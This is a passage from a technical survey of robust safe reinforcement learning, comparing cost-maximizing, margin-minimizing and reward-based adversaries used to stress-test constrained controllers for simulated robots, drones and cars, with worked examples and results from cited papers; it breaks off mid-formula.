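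Both attacks described here succeeded despite the problem. On one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a drone rewarded for speed, the ordinary agent had an average cost of 0.0 when undisturbed, yet the maximum cost attacker raised it to 79. The critic had probably learned from violations earlier in the agent's training. An attacker with access only to the finished agent would lack that data. Fan and colleagues' adversary learned from collisions alone and, with ε = 0.05, made an ordinary agent crash in 93.5% of episodes, although that agent never crashed when undisturbed. However, these episodes last at most 30 steps, so a collision follows soon after the disturbances that cause it. A signal based on distance to the unsafe set would give the adversary information before any violation, but it would also change the adversary's objective.

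An attacker may have no access to the cost signal. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* instead infers the constraint from demonstrations of safe behaviour. A network learns to distinguish the states in the demonstrations from those a reward-seeking learner visits, and the attack uses the network's output in place of the cost. True costs serve only to evaluate the attack.

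In four test settings with ε = 0.10, attacks guided by the inferred constraint produced average episode costs of 100.7, 70.2, 68.8 and 267.1, compared with at most 0.7 without an attack. Attacks guided by a scrambled version of the constraint produced costs of 52.8, 49.8, 14.9 and 83.9. The inferred constraint made the attacks more effective in all four settings, but in the first two, the scrambled version produced at least half as much cost.

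### Errors in the critic

Even with some violations in its data, a critic may be least accurate on dangerous actions, which are the ones the attacker searches for. A well-trained constrained agent seldom takes these actions, so the critic has few examples of their consequences. The attacker may then choose an action whose cost the critic overestimates and miss one that is dangerous. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks depend heavily on the quality of the learned critics.

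The results show that the implemented maximum-cost attacker is not the true maximizer, ν_MC. No attack with the same budget can produce a higher expected cost than ν_MC. Yet when the four-legged Ant had to run fast under a speed limit, the implemented attacker produced an average cost of 65.6, while the reward-maximizing attacker produced 120.7.

This matters because the guarantee holds only for the exact maximizer. If ν̂ is the attacker that a search actually finds, then

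C(π, ν̂) ≤ C(π, ν_MC).

An agent that keeps C(π, ν̂) below κ may still exceed κ against ν_MC. The result is conclusive only when the attacker finds a violation, and even then the average is subject to sampling error.

A proof of safety would need an upper bound on worst-case cost. Xu and colleagues' relaxed set of actions errs toward overestimating that cost, but the critic that evaluates those actions is a learned network and can overestimate or underestimate it. A tester can run several different attackers with the same budget and report the highest cost any of them causes. That figure is still a lower bound on the worst case, but it can be much closer than the cost found by the maximum cost attacker alone. For the Ant, adding the reward-maximizing attack almost doubles the highest cost found.

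## Adversaries paid for approaching unsafe states

A margin-minimizing adversary can learn before it causes a violation, because the distance to the unsafe set changes while the cost is still zero. In the earlier lane example, the first drift leaves the cost at zero but lowers the margin from 0.45 to 0.35, so the adversary is rewarded immediately.

### From the margin to the safety value

The safety margin g(s), which some papers write as h(x), can cover more than one limit. For a drone that must fly at a height z between 0.5 and 1.5, the margin is the smaller of z − 0.5 and 1.5 − z. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) use game theory to explain that the margin turns a "game of kind", in which the system either becomes unsafe or doesn't, into a "game of degree", which has a graded payoff.

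That payoff is the safety value, the lowest margin on the trajectory that starts at s:

V(s; π, ν) = min over t of g(s_t)

The controller tries to raise this number and the disturbance tries to lower it. The best the controller can guarantee is

V*(s) = max over π, min over ν, of V(s; π, ν).

The robust invariant set consists of the states where V*(s) is zero or more. From any other state, the disturbance can force a violation, even if the agent is currently safe.

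*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a point mass moving along a line. Its position x and velocity v must both stay between −2 and 2. The controller sets an acceleration between −1 and 1, and the disturbance adds up to 0.5 in either direction. Suppose the mass is at x = 1.2, with a margin of 0.8, and is moving towards the boundary at v = 1. With full braking and no disturbance, it stops after about 0.5, at x = 1.7, and the lowest margin is 0.3. A full disturbance against the brakes halves the deceleration, so the mass travels about 1.0 and reaches x = 2.2. V* is therefore about −0.2, although the current margin is 0.8.

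This system is simple enough to solve exactly, and Li and colleagues' algorithm learned a boundary close to the exact one. As expected, the set of states from which the controller could stay safe was smaller with disturbances than without.

### The discounted update

To learn V*, a critic needs a rule that relates the value of a state to the value of the next one. The lowest margin from now on is either the current margin or the lowest one still to come, so

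V*(s) = min{ g(s), max over u, min over d, of V*(s′) },

where the control u and the disturbance d together determine the next state s′. This is the Isaacs equation in discrete time. The order of max and min lets the disturbance respond to the control at each step, which is the cautious assumption.

Using the equation directly as an update can leave the critic stuck on a wrong value. If the agent can remain forever in a state whose margin is 0.5, the equation for that state becomes V = min{0.5, V}. The correct value, 0.5, satisfies this equation, but so does any lower number, so a critic that starts at −3 will stay there.

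Li and colleagues adapt a remedy from earlier work without disturbances and mix in the current margin:

target = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), V(s′) }

At each update, the algorithm

1. reads the current margin g(s);
2. looks up the critic's estimate for the next state, V(s′), which assumes that the controller and the adversary both follow their current policies;
3. keeps the smaller of the two numbers;
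4. multiplies it by γ and adds (1 − γ) times the current margin.

With γ = 0.9, the critic in the example now moves from −3 to −2.65, then to −2.335, and so on towards 0.5, with its error shrinking by a tenth each time. Li and colleagues proved that, in general, one update multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Such an update, called a contraction, has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. *MAGICS* (2024), a method for training controllers and disturbances together, interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode terminates immediately.

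The discount also makes the critic too optimistic. The discounted value is never lower than the true one, because every target includes a share of the current margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 until the agent fails and −0.1 from then on. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is positive whenever the failure is 19 or more steps away, so the critic would count those states as safe. With γ = 0.999, this happens only when the failure is 183 or more steps away. Li and colleagues proved that the discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, and then assume that γ is close enough. A practitioner would have to check whether it is, given how long failures take to develop.

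Random environments can make the value even more optimistic, because Rao and colleagues average V(s′) over the possible next states. If the next value is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.3, the average is 0.1, which looks safe even though half the outcomes lead to a violation.

### Total cost and lowest margin compared

Three invented trajectories of five steps show how the two payoffs differ. Each step with a negative margin costs 1.

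| Trajectory | Margin at each step | Total cost | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | 3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.2, −0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 |

A cost-maximizing adversary would choose trajectory A, while a margin-minimizing adversary would choose B. Which trajectory is worse depends on the hazard. If a machine overheats a little whenever it runs too fast, three small excesses may do more damage than one large one. If a robot arm presses against a person, the single deep violation is probably worse.

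Trajectory C is a near miss, with a lowest margin of 0.05 and a cost of 0. A trajectory whose margin never falls below 0.3 also has a cost of 0, so a cost-maximizing adversary has no reason to prefer the disturbances that produced C. A margin-minimizing adversary has reason to refine those disturbances because they led to a lower margin.

The discounted update also lowers the values of steps before a violation. With γ = 0.9 and the last margin of B as the final value, the values from the last step to the first are 0.3, 0.1, −0.6, −0.52 and about −0.44. The first step is safe, with a margin of 0.3, but its value is negative because of the violation two steps later.

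These advantages apply to the search for a violation. If the environment is deterministic and every unsafe step has a positive cost, a perfect cost-maximizing adversary and a perfect margin-minimizing adversary will both find a violation whenever one is possible. The margin matters because real adversaries have to learn from what they have tried.

Software testers use a similar reward. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) write the requirement on the tested system in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the distance stays above 4.7 metres throughout". At the end of each episode, the testing agent receives a reward equal to how strongly the system violated the requirement. For an "always stay above" requirement, this is usually the lowest margin on the trajectory with its sign reversed.

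Qin and colleagues also penalize the testing agent for breaking rules they set, because an unrestricted opponent can cause meaningless failures. In one test, a car merging into the lane could always have forced a sideways crash, so they required it to be ahead of the other car when it merged. After 371 training episodes, it caused a collision in about 76% of episodes. In a simpler chase on a grid, the trained agent caught its target from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for random opponents. The graded payoff worked in these tests, but they did not train an agent on a plain count of violations, so it is unclear how much the grading contributes.

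### Training a controller on the safety value

A controller that only maximizes the safety value would stay as far from danger as it could and ignore its task. Li and colleagues therefore train three policies. A safety policy raises the safety value and an adversary lowers it. A third policy does the task, maximizing reward while keeping the safety value at zero or above. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint.

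Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with disturbances up to half as strong as the controls. In the first, a cart had to reach a target while keeping the pole on top of it within 0.2 of vertical. In the second, a drone had to follow a circle without leaving its permitted range of heights. They compared their agents with a standard Lagrangian agent with a cost limit and with a method that used the safety value but did not account for disturbances. Under the learned adversary, both comparison methods broke the constraints substantially, while their own agents finished training with no violations. Without any disturbance, their agents also had no violations and earned about as much reward as the others.

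The failure of the second comparison method suggests that a safety value learned without disturbances does not protect against them. The zero violations are less conclusive, because the test adversary was the one that Li and colleagues' own agents had trained with. A new adversary trained against the finished agents might have found violations. The experiment also does not show that a margin is the better payoff, because none of the agents trained against a cost-maximizing adversary.

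The implementation also relaxes the theory's requirement that the safety value be at least zero in every state. The printed algorithm applies a single multiplier to the average safety value over a batch of states, so a high value in one state can offset a negative value in another, much as good episodes offset bad ones under an average cost limit. Li and colleagues warn that violations during training are considerable and recommend training only in simulation.

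### Whether to trust the learned value

Exact methods for computing V* become impractical beyond about five state dimensions. Hsu and colleagues chose a simulated race car with five so that they could train a controller and a disturbance by reinforcement learning, then test the result against a numerically computed worst-case disturbance. During training, they ranked policies on a leaderboard by playing them against one another, which should help prevent a controller from learning to handle only its latest opponent.

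Because the learned policy may not be safe by itself, a safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out. The filter simulates the safety policy taking over immediately after the action and computes every position the car could reach under any allowed disturbance. If none of these positions involves a collision, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows the last fallback plan that passed the check.

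With this filter, the car had no violations under the computed worst-case disturbance. When Hsu and colleagues used the learned model directly, it mostly performed well but had some violations. The guarantee therefore comes from the simulated check, which needs a reliable bound on the effects of the disturbance. Adversarial training produces a good fallback policy to check.

Errors in a learned value can matter much more on a larger system. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* reports a test on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions, in 50 trials against a learned disturbance. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials. It stayed safe in 38% with a filter that switched to the safety policy only when the predicted value fell below zero, and in 100% with a filter that limited how much the safety value could drop in one step.

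In theory, both filters keep the robot safe when it starts from any state in the robust invariant set, if the value is exact. The failures at 38% therefore probably come from errors in the learned components, and the stricter filter seems to have left a larger margin for those errors. The disturbance was a learned policy, so even the 100% result does not prove safety.

The same approach extends to contests between robots, where the opponent acts as the disturbance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), each robot learns a fallback policy, a safety critic with a 62-dimensional input, and a worst-case opponent.

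### Disturbing a world model

Many hazards involve states that are hard to write down. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) considers a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may stick or flip depending on friction, which the cameras cannot measure. The robot uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how an action will change those numbers.

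The model has no explicit forces for an adversary to apply, so the adversary alters the predicted next latent state. It tries to minimize a safety value that the critic learns through the discounted update described above. A latent safety filter then replaces the robot's intended action when this value is zero or negative.

The disturbance budget is the difficult part. Without one, an adversary could make the model predict a disaster that could never happen. Seo and Bajcsy require the altered prediction to be statistically close to the original and to resemble states in the training data. They set both thresholds from held-out recordings so that the budget covers a chosen share of real behaviour.

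On a simulated car for which the right answer could be computed, the filter marked 2.3% of safe states as unsafe and 6.6% of unsafe states as safe. Doubling the threshold for statistical closeness raised the first error rate to 73.3%, and halving it raised the second to 27.1%. Replacing statistical closeness with ordinary distance between latent states also made the filter less accurate, because states that are numerically close may be physically impossible to reach.

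In a simulated task where the arm had to slide one block onto another, the filter reduced failures from 54% to 19% for one task policy and raised successes from 44% to 73%. Without the requirement to resemble the training data, the arm never succeeded and still failed in 43% of trials. Seo and Bajcsy report that failures fell from 44% to 13% with the real arm and the egg. A suitable budget was evidently essential, since the same payoff with a poor budget produced a useless filter.

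### Objections to a margin-based payoff

Someone has to specify the margin, which is easy for a speed limit but hard for keeping an egg on a spatula. Seo and Bajcsy labelled failures frame by frame in 900 recordings and trained a classifier on these labels. In practice, the classifier serves as the margin. The labels are the same for an egg in the middle of the spatula and one at the edge. If the classifier reproduced them perfectly, trajectory C would give no signal, just as with a cost.

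The discount restores some gradation. With a margin of 1 before a failure and −1 from then on, and γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.90 five steps before the failure and −0.21 fifty steps before it. But this signal depends on having observed failures, and a discounted cost critic can provide a similar one. The margin therefore has to be graded itself to have its main advantage over cost. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that an inaccurate margin can misdirect the adversary.

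Even an accurate distance can be a poor measure of danger. A car one metre from a parked lorry may be safer than a car ten metres behind a lorry that is braking hard. The safety value corrects for this problem because it accounts for how the situation can develop, as it did for the point mass, but it does not measure how serious a violation would be.

Units cause a related difficulty when there are several constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pairs the safety value with a second adversary that attacks reward, and it combines constraints by taking the smallest margin. Suppose one disturbance puts a car 0.5 metres outside its lane and another puts it 0.3 metres per second over the speed limit. The margins are −0.5 and −0.3, so the lane violation counts as worse. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour, the second margin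 becomes −1.08 and the speed violation counts as worse. Changing the units does not change the true robust invariant set, because no margin changes sign, but it can change which failure the adversary looks for.

The remaining objection is that safety at the worst moment is a stricter requirement than an average cost limit. Li and colleagues criticize the average because it can hide danger in one state within the total for the whole trajectory. In some applications, however, the designer sets a positive limit because occasional violations are acceptable. An agent whose margin never falls below zero has no cost and so satisfies any limit, but an agent can satisfy a positive limit even if its margin sometimes falls below zero.

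If the cost limit is 2, only trajectory A exceeds it. A margin-minimizing adversary that could produce either trajectory would choose B, and a tester who looked only at the resulting cost would wrongly conclude that the agent was within its limit. Training against the margin may also be too strict. If the budget allows strong enough disturbances, the robust invariant set can be empty, and then no policy meets the requirement from any state, even where some policy could keep the average cost below the limit.

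## Whether the worst disturbances for reward and for safety coincide

A reward-minimizing adversary is a good test of safety only if the disturbances that lower return most also break the constraint. The definition of a constrained problem doesn't guarantee this. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a common formulation for uncertain environments. It takes the worst case for return and for each constraint separately, over the same set of possible environments, so the environment that is worst for return may not be the worst for safety.

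Whether the worst disturbance for reward is also the worst for safety depends on the task. The two adversaries' objectives are aligned if a safety violation lowers reward, as when a push topples a walking robot. They are opposed if a violation raises reward, as when a robot runs faster than its speed limit. They are unrelated if a violation barely changes reward.

### Opposed: the car with a speed limit

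The car commands a speed of 1.0 at each of 100 steps, and the adversary applies the same disturbance throughout.

| Disturbance | Return | Cost | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 80 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 90 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 110 | 100 | −0.1 |
| +0.2 | 120 | 100 | −0.2 |

The reward-minimizing adversary chooses −0.2, which is the safest disturbance in the table. This is no accident. The margin at each step is 1.0 minus the speed, so over the episode

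return = 100 − (sum of the margins).

Every unit of return that the adversary removes adds a unit of margin, so a larger budget makes the adversary a worse test of safety. With a budget of 0.4, it would lower return to 60 and raise the margin to 0.4. Even random noise would be a better test, because disturbances drawn uniformly from −0.2 to +0.2 would break the limit on about half the steps, for a cost of about 50.

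Liu and colleagues show something similar in a video of their Circle task, where a simulated car under the maximum action difference attack does its task badly but stays inside the safe region. They say the loss of reward may itself keep the agent away from risky places.

A very large budget can reverse the relationship. For robots that move along a line, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) bases the speed cost on the absolute value of velocity, so moving backwards too fast is also a violation. If the car's limit worked this way, a disturbance of −2.1 would send it backwards at 1.1, for a return of −110 and a cost of 100. The reward-minimizing adversary would then make the car break the limit at every step, but only with a budget above 2.0.

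### Aligned: leaving the lane ends the episode

Now suppose the car has no speed limit but must stay in its lane. It drives at 1.0, earns 1.0 per step and starts 0.45 metres from the edge. At each step the adversary can either slow it by 0.2 or push it 0.1 metres towards the edge, and the car doesn't steer back. Leaving the lane incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode.

Slowing the car at every step gives a return of 80 and a cost of 0. Five sideways pushes take it out of the lane, with a return of 5 and a cost of 1. The reward-minimizing adversary chooses the pushes, so it causes the violation without seeing the cost signal. It also prefers an exit at step 5 to one at step 100, whereas both give the cost-maximizing adversary the same total cost if there is no discounting.

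The two objectives can still require different disturbances near the end of the episode. With seven steps left, the car would earn 5 more if the adversary pushed it five times and 5.6 more if the adversary slowed it, so the adversary pushes. With six steps left, slowing the car would let it earn only 4.8 more, so the adversary slows it and stops trying to cause a violation. This test could therefore miss a weakness that appears only in the last few steps.

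Rao and colleagues use three aligned tasks, in which a robot must stay upright and a fall ends the episode. In their pendulum task, a full episode earns a return of 1,000. Agents trained by three of the five methods earned about 1,000 with no cost. Agents trained by the other two averaged a return of 506 with a cost of 0.60 and a return of 35 with a cost of 1.00, so return alone would have identified the unsafe methods.

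The agents that earn the most reward aren't always the safest. On Walker2d, the agents with the highest average return, 3,963, had an average cost of 0.25, while Rao and colleagues' own agents earned 2,870 with no cost. A fast walker can earn more overall even if it sometimes falls. But for any one walker, a push that topples it still takes away the reward it would have earned afterwards.

### Unrelated: drifting over a boundary

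In the Run task of Liu and colleagues, a robot has to stay within side boundaries and under a speed limit, and its reward at each step is how much closer it gets to a target. Suppose the target is far ahead and a false observation turns the robot 10 degrees off course. It still makes 98.5% of its normal forward progress, but it drifts 17 centimetres sideways for every metre it travels and will eventually cross the boundary.

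If an adversary could either disturb the steering or slow the robot by 5%, slowing it would lower return more. A reward-minimizing adversary would therefore leave the steering alone, even though disturbing it takes the robot over the boundary. The adversary would have almost no reason to look for this violation, whereas it actively avoids breaking the speed limit.

The same task is thus unrelated for one hazard and opposed for another. A task can also combine aligned and opposed hazards. In the Biased Pendulum task of *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the episode ends if the pole falls, and extra reward encourages moving the cart left. If there is a position limit on the left, a reward-minimizing adversary has a reason to topple the pole but not to push the cart over the limit.

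### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues begin their account of the opposed case with policies that are rewarding but unsafe. Let π* be the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy C(π) ≤ κ. They call a policy tempting if it has a higher return than π*, and a problem tempting if at least one such policy exists.

Every tempting policy breaks the constraint. To see why, suppose a policy π′ earned more than π* and also satisfied the constraint. Then π′ would be a permitted policy with a higher return than the best permitted policy, which is a contradiction. So

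if R(π′) > R(π*), then C(π′) > κ.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition of "best", but the result means that a sufficiently high return is evidence of a violation, even to someone who can't observe the cost. The return doesn't show how large the violation is.

In the car example with κ = 0, the best permitted policy commands 1.0 at every step and returns 100. A return above 100 means the average speed was above 1.0, so the car must have exceeded the limit on at least one step. The reverse doesn't hold, because a car that drives at 1.05 for one step and 0.8 for the other 99 breaks the limit but returns only 80.25.

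Rao and colleagues include a small tempting task based on position instead of speed. A point mass must keep its position x between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at x = 1.2. At rest at x = 0.9, it earns 0.87 per step. A disturbance that moved it to 1.1 would raise its reward to 0.98 but make it unsafe, while one that moved it to 0.7 would lower its reward to 0.68 but make it safer.

The cost limit κ also determines whether a problem is tempting. Suppose the car's top speed is 1.5. With κ = 100, a car that drives at top speed for the whole episode still satisfies the constraint, so no policy is tempting and the designer could ignore the cost. Liu and colleagues write that no policy can be tempting if κ exceeds the largest cost of a single step, but this appears to be a slip. The car's largest single-step cost is 1, yet with κ = 2 a car that speeds throughout exceeds the limit by 98. To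 guarantee that no policy is tempting, κ must be at least the largest possible total cost.

### Why the best policy sits on the limit

Liu and colleagues prove that the best permitted policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. Their general proof uses the same kind of mixture as the earlier example with a limit of 5.

Suppose C(π*) were below κ. Take any tempting policy π′, whose cost must be above κ, and set

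α = (κ − C(π*)) / (C(π′) − C(π*)).

This number lies between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent picks π′ with probability α and π* otherwise, and follows its choice until the episode ends. Its average cost is

α · C(π′) + (1 − α) · C(π*) = κ,

so the mixture is permitted. Its average return is above R(π*), because π′ earns more than π* and the agent sometimes follows it. That contradicts the assumption that π* was the best permitted policy, so C(π*) must equal κ.

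Without the random choice at the start of each episode, the result can fail. Suppose the car has a top speed of 1.5 and a cost limit of 25, and must drive at the same fixed speed in every episode. Its cost is 0 at any speed up to 1.0 and 100 at any higher speed, so the best permitted speed is 1.0, where the cost is well below the limit. If the car can choose at random, it can drive at 1.5 in a quarter of its episodes and at 1.0 in the rest, for an average cost of 25 and an average return of 112.5. Each unit of permitted cost then adds 0.5 to the average return. A Lagrangian agent would be indifferent between the two speeds at the same value, λ = 0.5.

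Liu and colleagues note that the random choice is often unnecessary, because in most environments the possible combinations of return and cost form a connected set. Connectedness ensures that some policy has a cost of exactly κ, but not that this policy has a higher return than one whose cost is below the limit, so a full proof would need a further condition.

The proof also works only for a constraint on the average cost over episodes. When κ is 0, the result holds trivially because every permitted policy has a cost of 0.

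### The reward-maximizing attack

If high return implies a violation, an attacker can look for violations by trying to raise return. Liu and colleagues' reward-maximizing attacker, ν_MR, raises it as far as the budget allows. In practice, it uses the same gradient search as their maximum cost attacker, with a reward critic in place of the cost critic. Ordinary training also raises return, but doing so can work as an attack on a constrained agent because the constraint may be the only thing that keeps its return down.

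The guarantee for the best permitted policy follows in three steps:

1. Under an observation attack, the agent in true state s acts as if it were in the false state ν(s). This is still a rule for choosing an action in each true state, so the attacked agent behaves like some other policy in the same environment.
2. If the attack raises return above R(π*), that other policy is tempting.
3. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, so C(π*, ν_MR) > κ.

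Any disturbance that raises the best permitted policy's return, even slightly, breaks the limit, so the attack doesn't have to find the true maximum. If a car commanding 1.0 receives disturbances of +0.2 and −0.1 on alternate steps, its return rises only from 100 to 105, but it breaks the limit on 50 steps.

The budget must still be large enough to raise return at all. An attack on observations can't affect a car that commands 1.0 whatever its sensors report, and it may fail against an agent that responds only weakly to its observations. Whether a given budget is large enough depends on both the task and the agent.

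### Where the guarantee stops

Trained agents are rarely optimal, and for any other agent a higher return isn't enough. A car that commands 0.7 earns 70, and the attack can raise this to 90 without causing a violation. The general condition is that the attacked return must exceed R(π*), the return of the best permitted policy:

if R(π, ν) > R(π*), then C(π, ν) > κ.

For a realistic task, nobody knows R(π*) exactly, and a permitted agent's return gives only a lower bound on it. Most of Liu and colleagues' agents stayed well below the cost limit, so better permitted policies may exist, and an attack that raises return may not have met the condition. An attack can also cause a violation without meeting the condition. On two of the Circle tasks, the implemented attack lowered return and still pushed average cost over the limit.

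Later theory has the same gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that teammates can locally offset the harm done by compromised agents, but the proof applies to a starting joint action whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit. It therefore doesn't cover a team that normally stays well below its limit.

The proof also assumes that the disturbance leaves the environment's rules unchanged. Suppose the car incurs a cost when it commands more than 1.0, perhaps to protect its motor, but earns reward for its actual speed. A tailwind of 0.2 raises its return from 100 to 120 without any violation. No permitted policy could have earned 120 without the wind, so the first step of the proof fails. An action disturbance avoids this problem if the agent could have chosen the altered action itself and both reward and cost depend on the action carried out. For external forces, such as the pushes in Rao and colleagues'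 experiments, raising return may well cause violations, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

Liu and colleagues also value the attack because it is hard to notice, since an operator who watches for drops in return would see none. Zhu and colleagues use a looser standard and call an attack stealthy if return falls by no more than a tolerated amount. Liu and colleagues argue that operators seldom set an upper threshold because it is hard to say when performance is too good. But their own theorem implies one, because in the original environment the average return can exceed R(π*) only if the constraint is broken. An operator could approximate this threshold with the highest return achieved by any agent that satisfies the constraint. R(π*) may be higher than that, so some alarms could be false.

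### How common benchmarks are built

The speed-limit tasks in Safety Gymnasium are tempting almost by construction, because the designers reportedly set each limit at half the top speed of an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) and *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) both give this rule, but the first puts the training at 10 million steps and the second at 1 million.

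*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also notes that breaking the limit doesn't affect the robot or its environment, and that ordinary PPO gets high reward and large costs. This is direct evidence that breaking the limit can increase reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related pattern on the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks, where two constrained algorithms got more reward than the paper's own method but struggled to satisfy the constraint.

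*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) points out that speed isn't the only thing that matters in these tasks. In one of Rao and colleagues' speed-limit tasks for the one-legged Hopper, their own agents earned a reward of 1,056 with no violations, while agents trained by a Lagrangian method earned 1,046 with an average cost of 17.1. An unsafe policy therefore need not be tempting, although every tempting policy is unsafe.

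The Circle task is tempting because its walls cut across the rewarded path. In Liu and colleagues' version, leaving aside a small term specific to each robot, the reward is

(distance from the centre × speed around the centre) / (1 + distance from the target circle).

In one example, a target circle has a radius of 6, with walls 5 from the centre on either side, and a robot always moves around the centre at a speed of 1. Beside a wall, the robot earns 5/2 = 2.5 if it stays inside and 6 if it crosses to the target circle. Where the circle runs between the walls, a return-minimizing adversary can reduce the reward without incurring any cost by making the robot leave the circle.

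The Goal task is harder to classify. As *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it, the robot earns reward for getting closer to a target and a bonus for reaching it, and then a new target appears. The robot incurs a cost when it enters any of eight hazard areas. Without discounting, every route to a target earns the same total reward for getting closer. A shortcut through a hazard therefore helps only by saving time, which may let the robot reach more targets before the episode ends. Entering a hazard beside the direct route saves no time.

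| Violation | Effect on reward | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding a speed limit | Usually more reward | Opposed |
| Crossing a wall in Circle | More reward near the target circle | Opposed |
| Crossing a side boundary in Run | Almost none | Unrelated |
| Entering a hazard in Goal | Saves time if it lies on the direct route | Opposed or unrelated |
| Hitting a pillar | Probably slows the robot | Probably aligned |
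| Falling in Hopper or Walker2d | Ends the reward | Aligned |

The rules for ending an episode can affect whether the worst disturbances for reward and for safety coincide. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses modified obstacle-avoidance tasks in which a violation either incurs a cost or ends the episode. If entering a hazard ends the episode, a reward-minimizing adversary gains a reason to push the robot in. Two studies that report results on "Safety Gym tasks" may therefore need different adversaries to find the same failures.

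Liu and colleagues leave tasks without tempting policies out of their analysis because an agent that maximizes reward in such a task also satisfies the constraint. This holds only without disturbances. The car can learn from reward alone to stay in its lane, because leaving would end the episode, but five disturbances can still push it out of the lane. The reward-minimizing adversary finds those disturbances. The reward-maximizing attack gains no reward from them, so it leaves the car in its lane with a return of 100 and a cost of 0.

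## Adversaries that attack reward and safety together

When a task combines aligned and opposed hazards, neither a reward-minimizing adversary nor a reward-maximizing attack would find both kinds of failure. A cost-maximizing adversary could find both, but it doesn't measure how well a safe agent performs its task under disturbances. Suppose one controller earns a reward of 75 without disturbances and 20 under the worst disturbance, while another earns 70 and 60. If neither ever breaks the safety limit, they score the same against a cost-maximizing adversary, although most designers would prefer the second.

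A designer who cares about both reward and safety therefore faces two worst cases:

maximize over π [ min over ν₁ of R(π, ν₁) ]  subject to  max over ν₂ of C(π, ν₂) ≤ κ.

For the car with a speed limit and κ = 0, the solution is a commanded speed of 0.8, the fastest that is safe under every disturbance. Its worst return is 60. A good training method should lead to this speed.

### One adversary with an adjustable price

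The simplest design uses one adversary that minimizes r − λc, the same quantity a Lagrangian agent maximizes. The game stays zero-sum, so Pinto and colleagues' alternating training loop still works.

Suppose the car commands 1.0 and the adversary can only push at full strength, forwards or backwards, for all 100 steps. Its two options give

- slowing the car: 80 − λ · 0 = 80
- speeding it up: 120 − λ · 100

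Speeding the car up gives the lower total only if 120 − 100λ < 80, which means λ > 0.4. Below 0.4, this adversary behaves exactly like a reward-minimizing one. If it could also use weaker pushes, the threshold would be 0.2, the same as for a penalty built into the reward.

While the agent's cost is below the limit, however, λ falls. Suppose the limit κ is 10, the step size is 0.001 and λ is 0.35. If the adversary slows the car and the cost is 0, each update lowers λ by 0.01, which gives the adversary even less incentive to cause a violation. This is an inference from the update rule, not an experimental finding. With κ = 0, λ would stay at 0.35, but the adversary would still attack only reward.

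Training could settle on an unsafe policy. Suppose κ = 0, the car's top commanded speed is 1.5, and λ starts at 0. If the agent commands 1.5, the car breaks the limit even when the adversary slows it to 1.3, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.3, the agent does better by commanding 1.2. The adversary then slows the car to exactly 1.0, and the agent scores 100, compared with 130 − 100λ for commanding 1.5. The cost in training is now zero, so λ stops rising. If it stops below 0.4, the adversary never speeds the car up. Without the adversary, the finished agent drives at 1.2 and breaks the limit at every step.

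A larger step size could avoid this outcome by carrying λ past 0.4. Allowing the adversary to push less hard could also avoid it. The adversary could then slow the car from 1.2 to 1.01 instead of 1.0, which would cause a violation with almost no loss to its own objective, and λ would keep rising until the agent dropped to 0.8. The example shows that the design can fail, but not how often it fails in realistic tasks.

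### Capping the task value with the safety value

Rao and colleagues use Lagrangian adversaries for their comparison methods. Their own method also has one adversary, but it combines reward and safety with a minimum instead of a weighted sum. Their joint Bellman operator is

Q(s, a, d) ← (1 − γ) · min{ r, K·g(s) } + γ · min{ r + E[V(s′)], K·S(s, a, d) }.

Here V(s′) is the joint value of the next state when the agent maximizes Q and the adversary minimizes it. S is the safety value, the discounted lowest margin that a safety critic predicts for the current agent and adversary. K is a large positive number that puts margins on the same scale as returns.

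When γ is close to 1, the second minimum dominates. Suppose K = 1,000 and the adversary has two options:

| Disturbance | Task value | Safety value | Smaller of task value and K × safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push backwards | 60 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Push forwards | 80 | −0.1 | −100 |

The adversary pushes forwards, even though this raises the task value. Rewards in this formulation are never negative, so a clearly negative safety value is always below the task value. The adversary can therefore attack safety before a multiplier rises.

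A value of K that is too small mainly makes the agent too cautious. With K = 100, the backward push would score 30 instead of 60, although the agent is safe. The agent would then give up reward to gain more distance from the unsafe set. Rao and colleagues prove that the cap has no effect on safe behaviour if

K ≥ (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ),

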